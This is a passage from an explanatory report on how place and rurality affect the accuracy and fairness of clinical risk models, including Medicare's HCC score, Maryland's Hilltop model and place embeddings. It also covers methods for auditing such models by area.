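In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted future costs and did not use race. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that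 correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### The test on 4.17 million people

Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, looked for a similar problem among rural patients. They used 2018 diagnoses from a national sample of 4,170,277 people in traditional Medicare to predict spending and deaths in 2019. They counted all counties outside metropolitan areas as rural (Rural-Urban Continuum Codes 4 to 9). About 21% of the sample (874,847 people) lived in rural counties.

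In 2019, 4.25% of the rural patients died, compared with 3.80% of the urban patients, although the rural patients looked slightly healthier by other measures. They were half a year younger on average, their average risk score was a little lower (1.17 against 1.19, before scaling), and Medicare spent 5.8% less on them.

Parikh and colleagues tested whether the score's inputs capture illness by training new models to predict death instead of spending from the same ages, sexes and diagnoses. The observed-to-expected ratio for deaths was 1.17 among rural patients and 0.96 among urban patients.

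The table gives the averages for people with and without Medicaid. The article describes the urban spending predictions as well calibrated but doesn't give their averages in the text.

| Group | Spending, predicted / observed | Ratio | Deaths, predicted / observed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rural, without Medicaid | $8,112 / $7,924 | 0.98 | 3.41% / 3.69% | 1.08 |
| Rural, with Medicaid | $12,810 / $11,599 | 0.91 | 5.53% / 6.73% | 1.22 |
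| Urban, without Medicaid | – | – | 3.61% / 3.50% | 0.97 |
| Urban, with Medicaid | – | – | 5.96% / 5.59% | 0.94 |

The ratios in the table are observed averages divided by predicted averages. For deaths among people without Medicaid, the article reports ratios of 1.04 for rural and 0.91 for urban patients, which do not match its own averages. Its overall rural ratio of 1.17 is also hard to reproduce, since weighting the two rural groups by size gives about 1.12. The size of the rural error is therefore uncertain, but its direction is the same in every version of the figures.

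Rural patients thus cost less than the score predicted and died more often than their diagnoses predicted. The gap in deaths was large among the half of patients with the highest predicted spending, where the death rate of rural patients with Medicaid was 2.34 percentage points higher than predicted (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 3.94). In the same half, the death rate of urban patients with Medicaid was 0.54 points lower than predicted, a difference that could be due to chance. The main results held when the researchers used a stricter definition of rural.

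The study tested version 24, which CMS has since replaced. According to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), the current model's weights come from traditional Medicare's 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending, the same years that Parikh and colleagues studied. CMS proposed retraining it on 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending but decided to keep the existing model for 2027. Nobody appears to have repeated the rural test on this model, but its training data probably have the same gaps.

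### Missing diagnoses and lower spending

The score can miss illness in rural patients because doctors record fewer diagnoses for them. *Are HCC Risk Scores a Reliable Health Status Indicator* (Holden, Knudson and colleagues, 2025) compared people in traditional Medicare who had the same chronic condition. Among those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 47% of urban patients had a score above 1.5, against 40% in the most isolated rural areas. For high blood pressure, the shares were 30% and 25%. Holden and colleagues note that rural patients see specialists less often, which gives doctors fewer chances to record a diagnosis.

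An earlier analysis, the Sheps Center's *CMS Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) 2014 Risk Scores Are Lower*, also found lower rural scores. It attributed part of the gap to differences in the care patients received and could not rule out differences in coding.

Private plans provide evidence that coding can change scores without any change in health. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025) that people have higher scores in private plans than they would have in traditional Medicare, partly because the plans document diagnoses more thoroughly. CMS expects coding trends alone to raise private plans' scores by 2.5% in 2027, which is more than the difference between the average rural and urban scores in the 2025 study.

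The second problem is that Medicare spends less on rural patients than on equally ill urban patients. This is consistent with Skinner and colleagues' finding that rural spending was lower at equal deprivation. Parikh and colleagues suggest that rural patients have less access to tests and treatment and rely more on primary care than on specialists. Part of the difference is due to price, since Medicare pays less for the same service in some places. When the researchers retrained the model on spending at standard prices, its errors shrank, but it still overpredicted rural spending relative to urban spending.

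In an invented example that combines both problems, two counties each have 200 people with equally severe lung disease. Doctors have recorded the disease for 180 of the urban patients and 140 of the rural ones. Each recorded patient costs an extra $10,000 a year in the urban county and $8,000 in the rural one, because rural patients get less treatment. A model without rurality gives every recorded patient the average weight, $9,125.

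| Model | Predicted for urban county | Predicted for rural county | Rural share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One weight for everyone | $1,642,500 | $1,277,500 | 44% |
| Separate weights for urban and rural patients | $1,800,000 | $1,120,000 | 38% |
| One weight, with rural diagnoses as complete as urban ones | $1,620,000 | $1,620,000 | 50% |

With one weight, the rural county has half of the illness but gets 44% of the money. It would still appear overpaid in a check of spending, because the model predicts $1,277,500 for patients who cost $1,120,000. The 2025 study also found higher predicted than observed spending together with unrecognised illness.

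Missing diagnoses explain the rural error in predicted deaths better than the weights that CMS trained on spending, which Parikh and colleagues blame. Their death models used new weights, trained on deaths, and still underestimated rural risk. Rural patients might also die more often than other patients with the same recorded illness because they reach a hospital later or smoke more, and the study cannot separate these causes from poor recording.

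### Whether a spending model should predict deaths

CMS designed the score to predict spending, so an error in predicted deaths may seem irrelevant. A fatal heart attack at home costs Medicare almost nothing, while arthritis is rarely fatal but can require years of expensive treatment. Accurate spending predictions also protect patients. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, explain that when a formula underpays for a group, insurers have an incentive to design plans that people in that group are less likely to join.

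By this standard, rural patients are not at a disadvantage. The score predicts more spending than they incur, so insurers could profit from enrolling them, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge. Yet in a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, co-author Kristin Linn says the flaw "translates directly into reduced payments" to rural providers and plans. That can be true only in comparison with what a score based on illness would pay, since payments based on the current score would exceed what rural patients now cost. Rural plans may not receive the full surplus, because the county rate already reflects low local spending.

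McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment*, argue that payments should not simply match past spending, because accurate predictions can keep spending too low for disadvantaged groups, who need payments above that level. They found that Medicare's formula overpredicts yearly spending for Black and Hispanic patients by $376 to $1,264, and they see this as a useful transfer of resources. By the same reasoning, the overprediction for rural patients ($188 without Medicaid and $1,211 with it) could help them if insurers spend the surplus on their care, but the 2025 study has no data on whether insurers do.

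The objection is much weaker when CMS uses the score to judge quality. Suppose a rural hospital treats 1,000 patients, and a model based on recorded diagnoses predicts 36 deaths. If 42 patients die because they were sicker than their records suggest, the hospital appears to have 17% too many deaths even if its care was good.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer's case suggests training a model to predict illness instead of cost. For rural patients, changing the label alone would not be enough. The models in the 2025 study that predicted death already used a label other than cost, but they still relied on diagnoses that doctors had not fully recorded. Deaths are also a poor basis for payments because they do not show how much a patient's treatment should cost.

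Better records would help with both labels. In the two-county example, complete rural diagnoses raise the rural share from 44% to 50%. Parikh and colleagues suggest using health surveys, which would not depend on doctor visits, to estimate missing diagnoses. Holden and colleagues suggest adding a measure of frailty calculated from insurance claims, but this would miss some of the same people.

Under a rule CMS has adopted for 2027, diagnoses from audio-only appointments will no longer count towards the score, which could make rural records less complete. CMS estimates an average effect of 0% but gives no separate figure for rural patients, who may rely more on telephone appointments where internet access is poor.

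### Why adding rurality could lower payments

Whether adding a rurality code corrects an error that affects rural patients depends on the label the model is trained to predict. Rural patients cost less than other patients with the same recorded diagnoses, so adding the code to a model trained on spending would lower its predictions for rural patients.

When a least-squares regression includes a yes-or-no column for a group, its average prediction for that group equals the group's average spending in the training data. Based on the 2025 study, adding a rural column in each payment group would therefore lower average predictions by roughly $188 (2.3%) for rural patients without Medicaid and $1,211 (9.5%) for those with it. In the two-county example, separate weights cut the rural share from 44% to 38%. Parikh and colleagues nonetheless list geographic inputs, and terms that combine rurality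 with diagnoses, among their possible remedies. With spending as the label, these would probably also lower predictions for rural patients.

Deprivation scores can have this effect too. Parikh and colleagues cite a study of 61,469 Medicare Advantage members in which each extra percentile on an area deprivation index was associated with about $11 less spending a year, after adjustment for age, sex and illness. A model that used the index would predict about $665 less spending a year for someone at the 80th percentile than for someone at the 20th. Adding the index did not significantly reduce payment errors for rural members.

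Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) argue in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is linked to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. They prove that, when the prediction changes linearly with the input, leaving it out cannot make predictions of the true outcome worse on average. Rurality seems to meet this condition in Medicare's regression, since rural patients cost less and die more often than urban patients with the same diagnoses. However, death is only one measure of need, and developers rarely have the data on the true outcome to check the condition directly.

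They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs, including age, sex, race and past spending. Another used only the 128 inputs that described current health. Whatever the size of the extra-help programme, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

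### Correcting for care that people did not get

Another approach is to predict the care people would have used if they had been able to get it. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, tried this with a survey of 55,698 adults aged 45 and over. Of these, 4,421 had seen no health professional and gave a reason other than not being ill. The researchers trained one model on everyone and another without this group.

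The second model predicted 8.92% more outpatient visits and 9.59% more hospital admissions. Among the poorest two-fifths, it predicted 28.20% more admissions, compared with 1.16% more among everyone else. Much of the overall increase comes from leaving out people who had no visits, which raises the average by 8.6% before any modelling. This alone raises the average by about 12% among the poorest two-fifths and 7% among everyone else. The gap in predicted admissions is much wider, perhaps partly because admissions are hard to model when 93% of people had none.

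Lee and colleagues state that they have not established that the second model is more accurate or fairer. Their inputs included rural residence, but they report no separate results for rural people. Medicare would also need survey data to use this method, because claims record only the care people received. In the two-county example, training only on patients with full access to treatment would raise the weight to $10,000 for everyone. If the total budget stayed the same, the rural share would still be 44%, because this change would not add the missing diagnoses.

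Reitsma and colleagues offer a method that changes payments directly. They trained a spending model on White patients only and used it to estimate what patients from minority groups would have cost with the same access to care. They then set payment targets $300 to $604 a year higher for each group and adjusted the formula to meet them without raising total spending. After the adjustment, the share of spending variation that the formula explained fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

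CMS could do the same for rural patients by training the model on urban patients. If the resulting target were $500 more per rural patient, each urban patient's payment would have to fall by about $133, given the rural and urban shares in the 2025 study. This could raise rural payments even when diagnoses are missing from patients' records, but it would not identify those patients. Reitsma and colleagues recommend that policymakers consult widely before setting such targets.

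## How much accuracy place data add: Maryland and a national maternity survey

Medicare's risk score leaves out location, but Maryland gives doctors a different score for their Medicare patients that includes race, neighbourhood deprivation and local shortages of doctors. The Hilltop Institute, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, built it with the state health department and has tested whether more detailed neighbourhood data improve it. Other researchers have run similar tests on members of a Californian health plan and on new mothers across the United States. Most of these tests found small gains in accuracy or none.

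### Maryland's monthly scores

*Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models* (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which estimates a patient's chance of an avoidable hospital stay or emergency visit in the next month. Avoidable stays and visits are those for conditions that good outpatient care can often control, such as heart failure, asthma or diabetes. Hilltop has sent the scores to primary care practices since 2019. In December 2025 it scored 340,465 patients in the state's primary care programme, and their average risk was 0.45%. Hilltop intends each practice to rank its own patients by score and have its care managers focus on those at the top.

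The model is a logistic regression. Each row describes one patient in one month, and the outcome is whether that patient had an avoidable event the next month. Hilltop retrains the model every quarter, and an automatic procedure drops the inputs that add little. CRISP's *The Hilltop Pre-AH Model* (2024), a fact sheet from Maryland's health data exchange, lists 204 candidate inputs, 41 of them environmental.

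Only four place inputs remained in the January 2026 version. Living in a county with a partial shortage of primary care multiplied the odds of an event by 1.198, and living in a county with a county-wide shortage of mental health care multiplied them by 1.094. Each percentile of the area's national deprivation rank multiplied the odds by 1.003, so they are about 20% higher at the 80th percentile than at the 20th. That difference would raise an average patient's risk from 0.45% to 0.54%. Population density had almost no effect. By comparison, a diagnosis of heart failure multiplied the odds by 1.504.

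The two shortage inputs probably change few decisions. They describe whole counties, and most of a practice's patients presumably live in the same county, so the inputs leave the practice's ranking of its patients mostly unchanged, as region did in the first version of the veterans' suicide model. The deprivation rank differs between census tracts, so it can change the order of patients within a practice. But it comes from the Neighborhood Atlas, which relies on house prices and so may understate deprivation in poor tracts where houses are expensive.

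Maryland's model had a rurality index among its candidate inputs until November 2024, when Hilltop removed it because its data still used 2010 census boundaries. The 2020 census changed the number and shape of the tracts, and the old ones did not map directly onto the new ones. The removal left the model without a measure of rurality, but it does not show whether the index was useful.

Place matters more for patients with less than twelve months of claims, because their scores come from a version of the model that has only demographic and area inputs. Goetschius and colleagues explain that these inputs "compensate" for the missing ones. If an illness is more common among Black patients, for example, the weight on race grows in the version that lacks diagnoses. Hilltop trains this version on patients with complete records, so it may fit new enrollees less well.

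In six monthly releases in 2025, the 10% of patients with the highest scores from the full model had between 44.8% and 49.6% of the following month's avoidable events. The Hilltop Institute's *New Health Services Research Article Documents Accuracy of Hilltop Pre-AH Model* (2021) gives a similar figure for April 2020 (48.7%) and reports that the scores predicted these events significantly better than Medicare's own risk score. These figures are for all the inputs together, so they don't show how much place data add.

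### Finer areas and an audit for race and sex

Goetschius (2023), in *Assessing performance of ZCTA-level and Census Tract-level social and environmental risk factors*, tested whether finer neighbourhood data would improve accuracy. The study used claims from September 2018 to July 2021 for 465,749 Maryland Medicare patients. It started with 144 inputs on medical history and demographics, then added 37 social inputs from 11 public sources, once by ZIP area and once by census tract. A Maryland ZIP area has about 13,000 residents on average, several times as many as a typical tract.

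The finer data did not greatly improve the model's fit or predictions, but they changed which social inputs the selection procedure kept. Social data at either scale also reduced the share of risk that the model attributed to race and to having Medicaid. But in the January 2026 version, which uses tract data, being Black still multiplied the odds by 1.318 when all other inputs were equal.

Hilltop shows care managers the main reasons for each patient's score, but only those a clinician could act on, so area income never appears. A patient's list might include diabetes and a missed flu vaccination but not the neighbourhood, even if it had also raised the score.

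*Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events for Race- and Sex-Based Bias* (Goetschius, Sun and colleagues, 2024) audited the working model and found no evidence of meaningful bias by race or sex. This is reassuring, but a regression that includes race and sex as predictors passes one common check almost automatically, because fitting it matches the average prediction for each group to that group's average outcome. The model could still overestimate risk for Black patients in some districts and underestimate it in others. The outcome label also has the same weakness as Alberta's emergency visits, because patients who never reached a hospital count as having had no event. The audit did not cover rurality.

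### Why area scores predict illness but add little

Neighbourhood measures predict illness. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data Identifies Better Ways to Measure Social Risk* (2026) summarises Limburg and colleagues' comparison of eight area measures in 2.8 million patients. Patients in the most deprived areas were in some cases more than twice as likely as those in the least deprived to have hypertension, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. Area measures generally predicted these diagnoses better than personal measures did, but they did not predict deaths better.

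The eight measures included a French deprivation index, two indices of segregation by race and income that the study treated as one measure, and a score designed to measure vulnerability to disasters. Singh's Area Deprivation Index, with proper z-scores, worked most evenly across racial groups, ages, and urban and rural areas. In rural areas, it predicted the three diagnoses better than the Neighborhood Atlas version did, but the two versions predicted deaths about equally well. As in Maryland, census tracts did about as well as the smaller block groups.

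However, Limburg and colleagues measured how strongly each index was linked to illness, not how much it would improve a model that already included a patient's medical history. A link between place and illness can be real and still do little to improve the ranking of individual patients, as with suicide among veterans.

*Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models* (Schuler, O'Súilleabháin and colleagues, 2020) measured how much accuracy neighbourhood data added to predictions of seven outcomes over the next year. The study used the records of 2,951,588 adult members of Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in Northern California. The basic model had 123 inputs, including 117 groups of diagnoses. The researchers then added 27 neighbourhood variables, on topics such as deprivation, transport, crime, food shops and pollution, and tried three kinds of machine learning.

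The most accurate kind of model was a neural network. Its AUC was 0.94 for death and 0.73 for emergency visits, with or without the neighbourhood variables. For high costs, it was 0.85 without them and 0.84 with them. Adding laboratory results and body mass index also made almost no difference.

A likely reason is that poverty affects next year's hospital use largely through illnesses that doctors have already recorded. In an invented example, a poor district and a rich district have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in the poor district and 50 in the rich one have heart failure. In both, 20% of people with heart failure and 2% of those without it have an avoidable hospital stay in a year.

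- If a model has only the address, it predicts a risk of 3.8% in the poor district and 2.9% in the rich one, which is a useful difference.
- If the records list every case of heart failure, the address adds nothing, because the risk is 20% or 2% in both districts.
- If doctors have diagnosed only half the cases in the poor district, the address helps again. Among people with no recorded heart failure, the risk is 2.9% in the poor district and 2.0% in the rich one.

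Place data should therefore improve predictions most where health records are sparse. Kaiser members all have insurance and use one health system with shared records, so findings from them may not apply to people who rarely see a doctor. Schuler and colleagues also suggest that neighbourhood data may be more useful for predicting more than a year ahead, citing a study in which such data improved predictions of long-term death after a heart attack. But PREVENT, which predicts risk over ten years, gained little from its optional inputs.

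Earlier results were also mixed. At Duke University, Bhavsar and colleagues found that a neighbourhood index did not improve predictions of health care use over three years. In heart failure research, neighbourhood data improved predictions for Black patients but not for others. The heart failure result weakens Schuler and colleagues' argument that a benefit for any sizeable group would have produced a small overall gain. A gain confined to a tenth of patients could easily be too small to see in an overall AUC rounded to two decimal places. Their data also lacked reliable information on race, so they could not check for a gain limited to one racial group.

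### A learned description of place

The neighbourhood inputs in these models are figures that people chose, such as a poverty rate. In October 2026, Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) reported tests of a different kind of input in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*. Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model compresses data about each area into 330 numbers, called an embedding, which other models can use as an input. The data cover weather, air quality, web searches, types of business and how busy those businesses are. The model learns to compress them by reconstructing the original data from the compressed version, without any information on disease. No single number in the embedding has a clear meaning, so a planner could not tell which feature of a place had raised a patient's risk.

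One test used the embeddings to predict symptoms of postpartum depression in 332,970 mothers who answered a national survey about births from 2012 to 2021. About 14% reported always or often feeling depressed or hopeless, or having little interest in doing things. The baseline model used the mother's state, education, smoking, body mass index and marital status. The new model replaced the state with the embedding. Neither model used race or ethnicity. The researchers registered their analysis plan before training any model on the outcomes, and set the test data aside in advance.

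The table shows the AUC for mothers from states in the training data, for mothers from states excluded from it (a leave-region-out test), and for births in 2020–21 predicted using data from earlier years.

| Mothers tested | Baseline | With place embedding | With income and Medicaid | With all of these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States seen in training | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.636 | 0.637 |
| States not seen in training | 0.615 | 0.618 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
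| Births in 2020–21 | 0.619 | 0.620 | 0.629 | 0.630 |

In the main test, the embedding raised the AUC by 0.0020 (95% confidence interval 0.0008 to 0.0031). In 1,000 pairs of mothers, each pairing one with symptoms and one without, the baseline would rank about 622 pairs correctly and the model with the embedding about 624. The gain was 0.0038 in unseen states, where the baseline had no useful information about place. The embedding also did better there than random numbers did. For the later births, the gain was 0.0006, which could be due to chance.

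A mother's own income and Medicaid status helped far more than the embedding, which provided 15% of the improvement that these two facts did and added little once the model had them. This is consistent with the weak correlations that Limburg and colleagues found between area and personal measures. The embeddings describe places in 2022 to 2024, after all the births, so the test does not show how well they would work in a live forecast. Google makes the embeddings and employs many of the researchers, though an outside researcher led the work on depression.

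### Differences between places and within them

The survey file identifies a mother's location only by her state and whether her county is urban or rural. This gives 87 locations with about 3,800 respondents each. Every mother in a location has the same embedding, so the embedding can help a model distinguish between locations but not between two mothers in the same location whose other answers match.

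Suppose two locations have 1,000 mothers each, half of them poor. The table shows an invented share with depression in each group.

| Location | Poor mothers | Other mothers | All mothers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 22% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 18% | 6% | 12% |

A model that used only location would correctly score every mother in A four points higher than if she lived in B, but it would miss the 12-point gap between poor mothers and others within each location.

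The survey showed the same pattern. Muslim and colleagues had identified 21 gaps in performance between groups defined by race, ethnicity and urban or rural residence, and the embedding closed none of them. The largest gap was for Asian mothers. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of all cases, the models caught only 39.8% of cases in this group, with or without the embedding. One possible cause is that smoking, weight and marital status are poor guides to depression among Asian mothers, which a description of the mother's home state would not fix. The new analysis replaces an earlier one of the same survey by its lead researcher, which had a title about reducing such disparities.

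A smaller area might help more, since it would include fewer kinds of people, but the Maryland test suggests the improvement could be modest. A questionnaire about the mother's mood would measure the outcome far more directly.

### How a tiny gain changes who gets help

Even a gain of 0.002 or 0.004 in AUC can change who gets screened. The AUC compares all patients who had the outcome with all those who didn't, but many patients can have nearly identical scores close to the screening threshold, where a small change in score can move them across it.

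In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 new mothers, 140 of whom have depression, and can call the 200 with the highest risk scores. The last 30 places on its list go to urban mothers, five of whom have depression. Just below the cut-off are 30 rural mothers with slightly lower scores, six of whom have depression. Adding a place input to the model raises the rural mothers' scores by half a point, which moves them above the 30 urban mothers. The clinic now calls 30 different women, 15% of its list, and finds one more case. The AUC rises by only 0.00025, because the model now correctly orders 30 more of the 120,400 pairs of one mother with depression and one without.

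The survey results show a similar shift. Muslim and colleagues estimated what would happen in the unseen states if a screening programme followed up the 20% of mothers with the highest scores. Per 100,000 births, adding the embedding would move a net 810 of the 20,000 follow-up places from urban to rural mothers. The programme would find 157 more rural cases and 70 fewer urban ones, a net gain of 87. The confidence interval runs from 13 fewer cases to 191 more, so the gain could be due to chance. Across the United States, the shift would mean finding about 5,640 more rural cases a year, with 23,474 more false alarms among rural mothers.

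The effect reversed at the lower threshold, which was meant to catch 80% of cases. With the embedding, the programme would find 1,722 fewer rural cases a year and raise 17,723 fewer false alarms among rural mothers. Whether the embedding helps or harms rural mothers with depression therefore depends on the threshold, and the AUC shows neither effect.

Muslim and colleagues recommend that a programme decide openly how many screening slots to give rural and urban mothers, so that adding place data to a model does not change the split unnoticed. They would use place data to plan outreach to whole communities, and questionnaires or other personal information to identify individual mothers. This fits the evidence better than using place to rank mothers, since the AUC stayed below 0.64 even with the mother's income and Medicaid status included.

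## How to audit a model for the effects of place

In the maternity survey, adding place to the model barely changed the AUC but would have moved hundreds of screening slots from urban to rural mothers. An audit therefore has to count, separately for each type of area, who gets help, whom the model misses and whose risk it gets wrong.

Few evaluations check fairness between subgroups, and comparisons by place are also uncommon. The systematic review *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* covers 17 studies, none of which described a method for addressing fairness. *Support Vector Machine Models for Cancer Detection and Related Clinical Applications*, a review of one type of machine learning, found that researchers rarely or inconsistently reported fairness between subgroups, and that results for demographic groups were sparse. *Community medical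 centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) describes the gap between rural and urban patients as commonly overlooked and cites studies in which models often performed worse for rural patients. The published subgroup checks on QRISK3 and on Maryland's score also left out rurality.

Reporting guidance is ahead of practice. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting prediction models, has 27 items. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) counts eleven that call for developers to consider underserved populations.

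### List every input that depends on an address

An auditor starts by listing the geographic inputs: coordinates, rurality codes, health regions, deprivation scores and census measures. Less obvious ones include the clinic's identifier, the distance to a hospital and a flag for a missing postcode. The auditor also checks the components of composite scores, since some, such as Ontario's, include the neighbourhood's ethnic make-up.

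For each input, the list should include the source file and its year, the size of the area, and how the software treats a postcode that matches several areas. It should also include the share of people with no value, split by rurality. An audit limited to complete records would miss people like the children the Alberta study excluded.

### Test what place reveals about race and income

The auditor then trains a separate model, called a probe, to predict race from the geographic inputs alone, and measures its AUC on people it was not trained on. In the hypothetical district from the first section, 80% of the minority and 42.5% of everyone else lived in the north half. A probe that uses only which half a person lives in has an AUC of 0.69 there, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

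Other inputs may already carry the same information, so a second comparison is useful:

added information = AUC for race from all inputs − AUC for race from all inputs except place

If the probe predicts race with an AUC of 0.76 with place and 0.75 without it, removing place will hide little about race, because other inputs, such as insurance type or patterns of care, predict it nearly as well. If the AUCs are 0.80 and 0.60, most of the information about race comes from place. The auditor can repeat the test for income, using survey answers or enrolment in a low-income programme. Running the probe within each region is also useful, because an input such as altitude can be a proxy for different groups in different places.

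The probe needs race or income data for at least a sample of patients. Some methods estimate race from a person's address. An auditor who used those estimates would find that addresses predict race even if they don't.

A high AUC shows that a model could use place as a proxy, but not that it does so or that anyone receives a worse score as a result.

### Why SHAP values cannot show proxy use

Developers often answer questions about an input with SHAP values. For each patient, these add up to the score:

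score = average score + SHAP value of input 1 + SHAP value of input 2 + …

The sum that gives a patient's log-odds includes a term for race only if race is an input. If living in a deprived area adds 0.3 to the log-odds, it adds 0.3 whether the area's residents are mostly Black or mostly White, and whether or not their true risk is higher.

Importance is also divided among related inputs, as it was in the 2019 Ontario models. Latitude, longitude, health region and a rurality code may each rank low even though together they matter a great deal.

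SHAP values are more informative when an auditor adds up those of all the geographic inputs for each patient and averages the totals by race. If the average is +0.20 for Black patients and +0.05 for White patients, the geographic inputs raise Black patients' scores more on average. The auditor needs outcome data to tell whether the difference corrects an underestimate or creates an overestimate.

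A more direct test changes the suspected proxies and measures how far the predictions move. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used this test in *KAISEN*, a five-stage audit program, on synthetic patients with known, planted biases. Their probe gives a disadvantaged group the proxy values of a reference group. When the probe changed the right columns, the diagnostic classified all 144 test cases correctly, including those with no planted bias. When it changed unrelated columns, the diagnostic identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to faulty labels in the other 12, with no warning of a problem. An auditor who tests the rurality code but forgets longitude could get the same false reassurance.

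### Retrain the model without place

Ablation shows what place does to the decisions. The auditor removes all the geographic inputs together, because a model that loses its rurality code may recover it from coordinates, and then retrains and tests on the same people. For each group, the average change in score is:

change for group g = average over g of (score with place − score without place)

The auditor should also use each version's scores to select as many people as the programme can actually take. Removing inputs one at a time can then show which of them caused a change.

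In this invented audit, a health system scores 80,000 urban and 20,000 rural people for the risk of an emergency admission. Over the next year, 4,000 urban and 1,200 rural people have one. A nurse programme gives its 5,000 places to the people with the highest scores. The audit compares two versions of the model that differ only in the rurality code. Precision is the share of people offered a place who have an emergency admission, and the share caught is the share of all emergency admissions that occur among people offered a place.

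| Measure | Urban, without rurality | Rural, without rurality | Urban, with rurality | Rural, with rurality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places offered | 4,400 | 600 | 3,850 | 1,150 |
| Places per 100 people | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Events caught | 1,200 | 180 | 1,090 | 300 |
| Precision | 27.3% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 26.1% |
| Share of events caught | 30.0% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 25.0% |

The problem does not show in the overall figures, which barely change when the model includes rurality. Of the 5,200 events, the model catches 1,380 (26.5%) without rurality and 1,390 (26.7%) with it, and overall precision rises from 27.6% to 27.8%.

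Precision by group is misleading. Without the code, precision is higher for rural people (30.0% against 27.3%), but only because the model underestimates their risk, so those who reach the cut-off are at especially high risk. When the model serves rural people better, their precision falls to 26.1%. The AUC among rural people can also fail to show the underestimation.

The gap between rural and urban areas shows up in the share of events caught and the number of programme places per 100 people. When the model omits rurality, the programme misses 85% of rural events and 70% of urban ones.

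Adding the code moves 550 programme places from urban to rural people, which catches 120 more rural events and 110 fewer urban ones. The net gain of 10 could easily be due to chance, with a rough range from 16 fewer to 36 more. The argument for including rurality here is that the programme reaches rural patients about as often as urban ones without a measurable drop in total events caught. This argument assumes that the label means the same thing in rural and urban areas, which was not true of spending in Medicare's risk score.

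### Cross rurality with deprivation and race

A correction that is right for rural people on average can still be wrong for some of them. Suppose the model with the rurality code predicts an average risk of 6% for 20,000 rural people, in rich and poor areas alike. That gives 1,200 expected events, and if 1,200 occur, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. When the same people are split by deprivation, the ratio is no longer 1 in each group.

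| Rural people | Number | Expected events | Observed events | Ratio | Places per 100 people | Share of events caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less deprived areas | 14,000 | 840 | 700 | 0.83 | 5.7 | 30% |
| Most deprived areas | 6,000 | 360 | 500 | 1.39 | 5.8 | 18% |

The two groups get almost the same number of places per person, but counting events reveals a gap. People in the most deprived areas are sicker, and the programme misses 82% of their events. The same table by race could reveal another gap, as could one that combines all three traits, if there is enough data.

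The auditor should not assume that rural people will be at a disadvantage. *Development and validation of a successful aging prediction model for older adults*, a study from China, found that its model identified only 43.6% of the urban residents with the outcome and worked better for rural ones. The model performed worst in the lowest-income group, where only 18.2% of the people it flagged had the outcome.

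Roy and colleagues argue that the decision a model supports should determine which measure counts most. For a score that allocates follow-up after a hospital stay, they choose missed cases, because a missed patient goes home without help. For a sepsis alert, they compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because nurses start to ignore alerts that are too frequent. For a predicted chance of death that doctors read as a number, they choose calibration. By this reasoning, an audit of the nurse programme should check missed cases, and an audit of QRISK3 should check calibration above all, because doctors compare its score with a 10% threshold.

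They summarise calibration in a group with the expected calibration error. It sorts people into bins by predicted risk and averages the errors:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of the group in the bin × |observed rate − average predicted risk|)

A low average error can hide a large error in one score bin. In synthetic data, the error in the worst bin was about five times the average. If a score has a treatment threshold, the bin around that threshold is worth checking separately.

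The equalized-odds difference compares missed cases and false alarms between groups. It is the larger of two gaps, one in the share of events the model catches and the other in the share of event-free people it flags. In the invented audit, adding the rurality code reduces the difference from 0.15 to 0.02.

Improving one measure may not improve another. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated the scores of each group separately, calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs, but the equalized-odds difference improved in only 19. Separate thresholds for each group reduced that difference in all 48 runs. The patients were simulated, so these results may not hold in a real hospital.

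### Measure who benefits

Missed cases and false alarms have different costs, and groups start with different amounts of illness. Subgroup net benefit combines these facts in one number. The usual net benefit of a model is:

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N

TP is the number of people offered help who have the event, FP is the number offered help who do not, and N is the size of the group. The threshold t is the risk at which the expected benefit of offering help equals its burden. If t is 10%, then t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives offset the benefit of one true positive.

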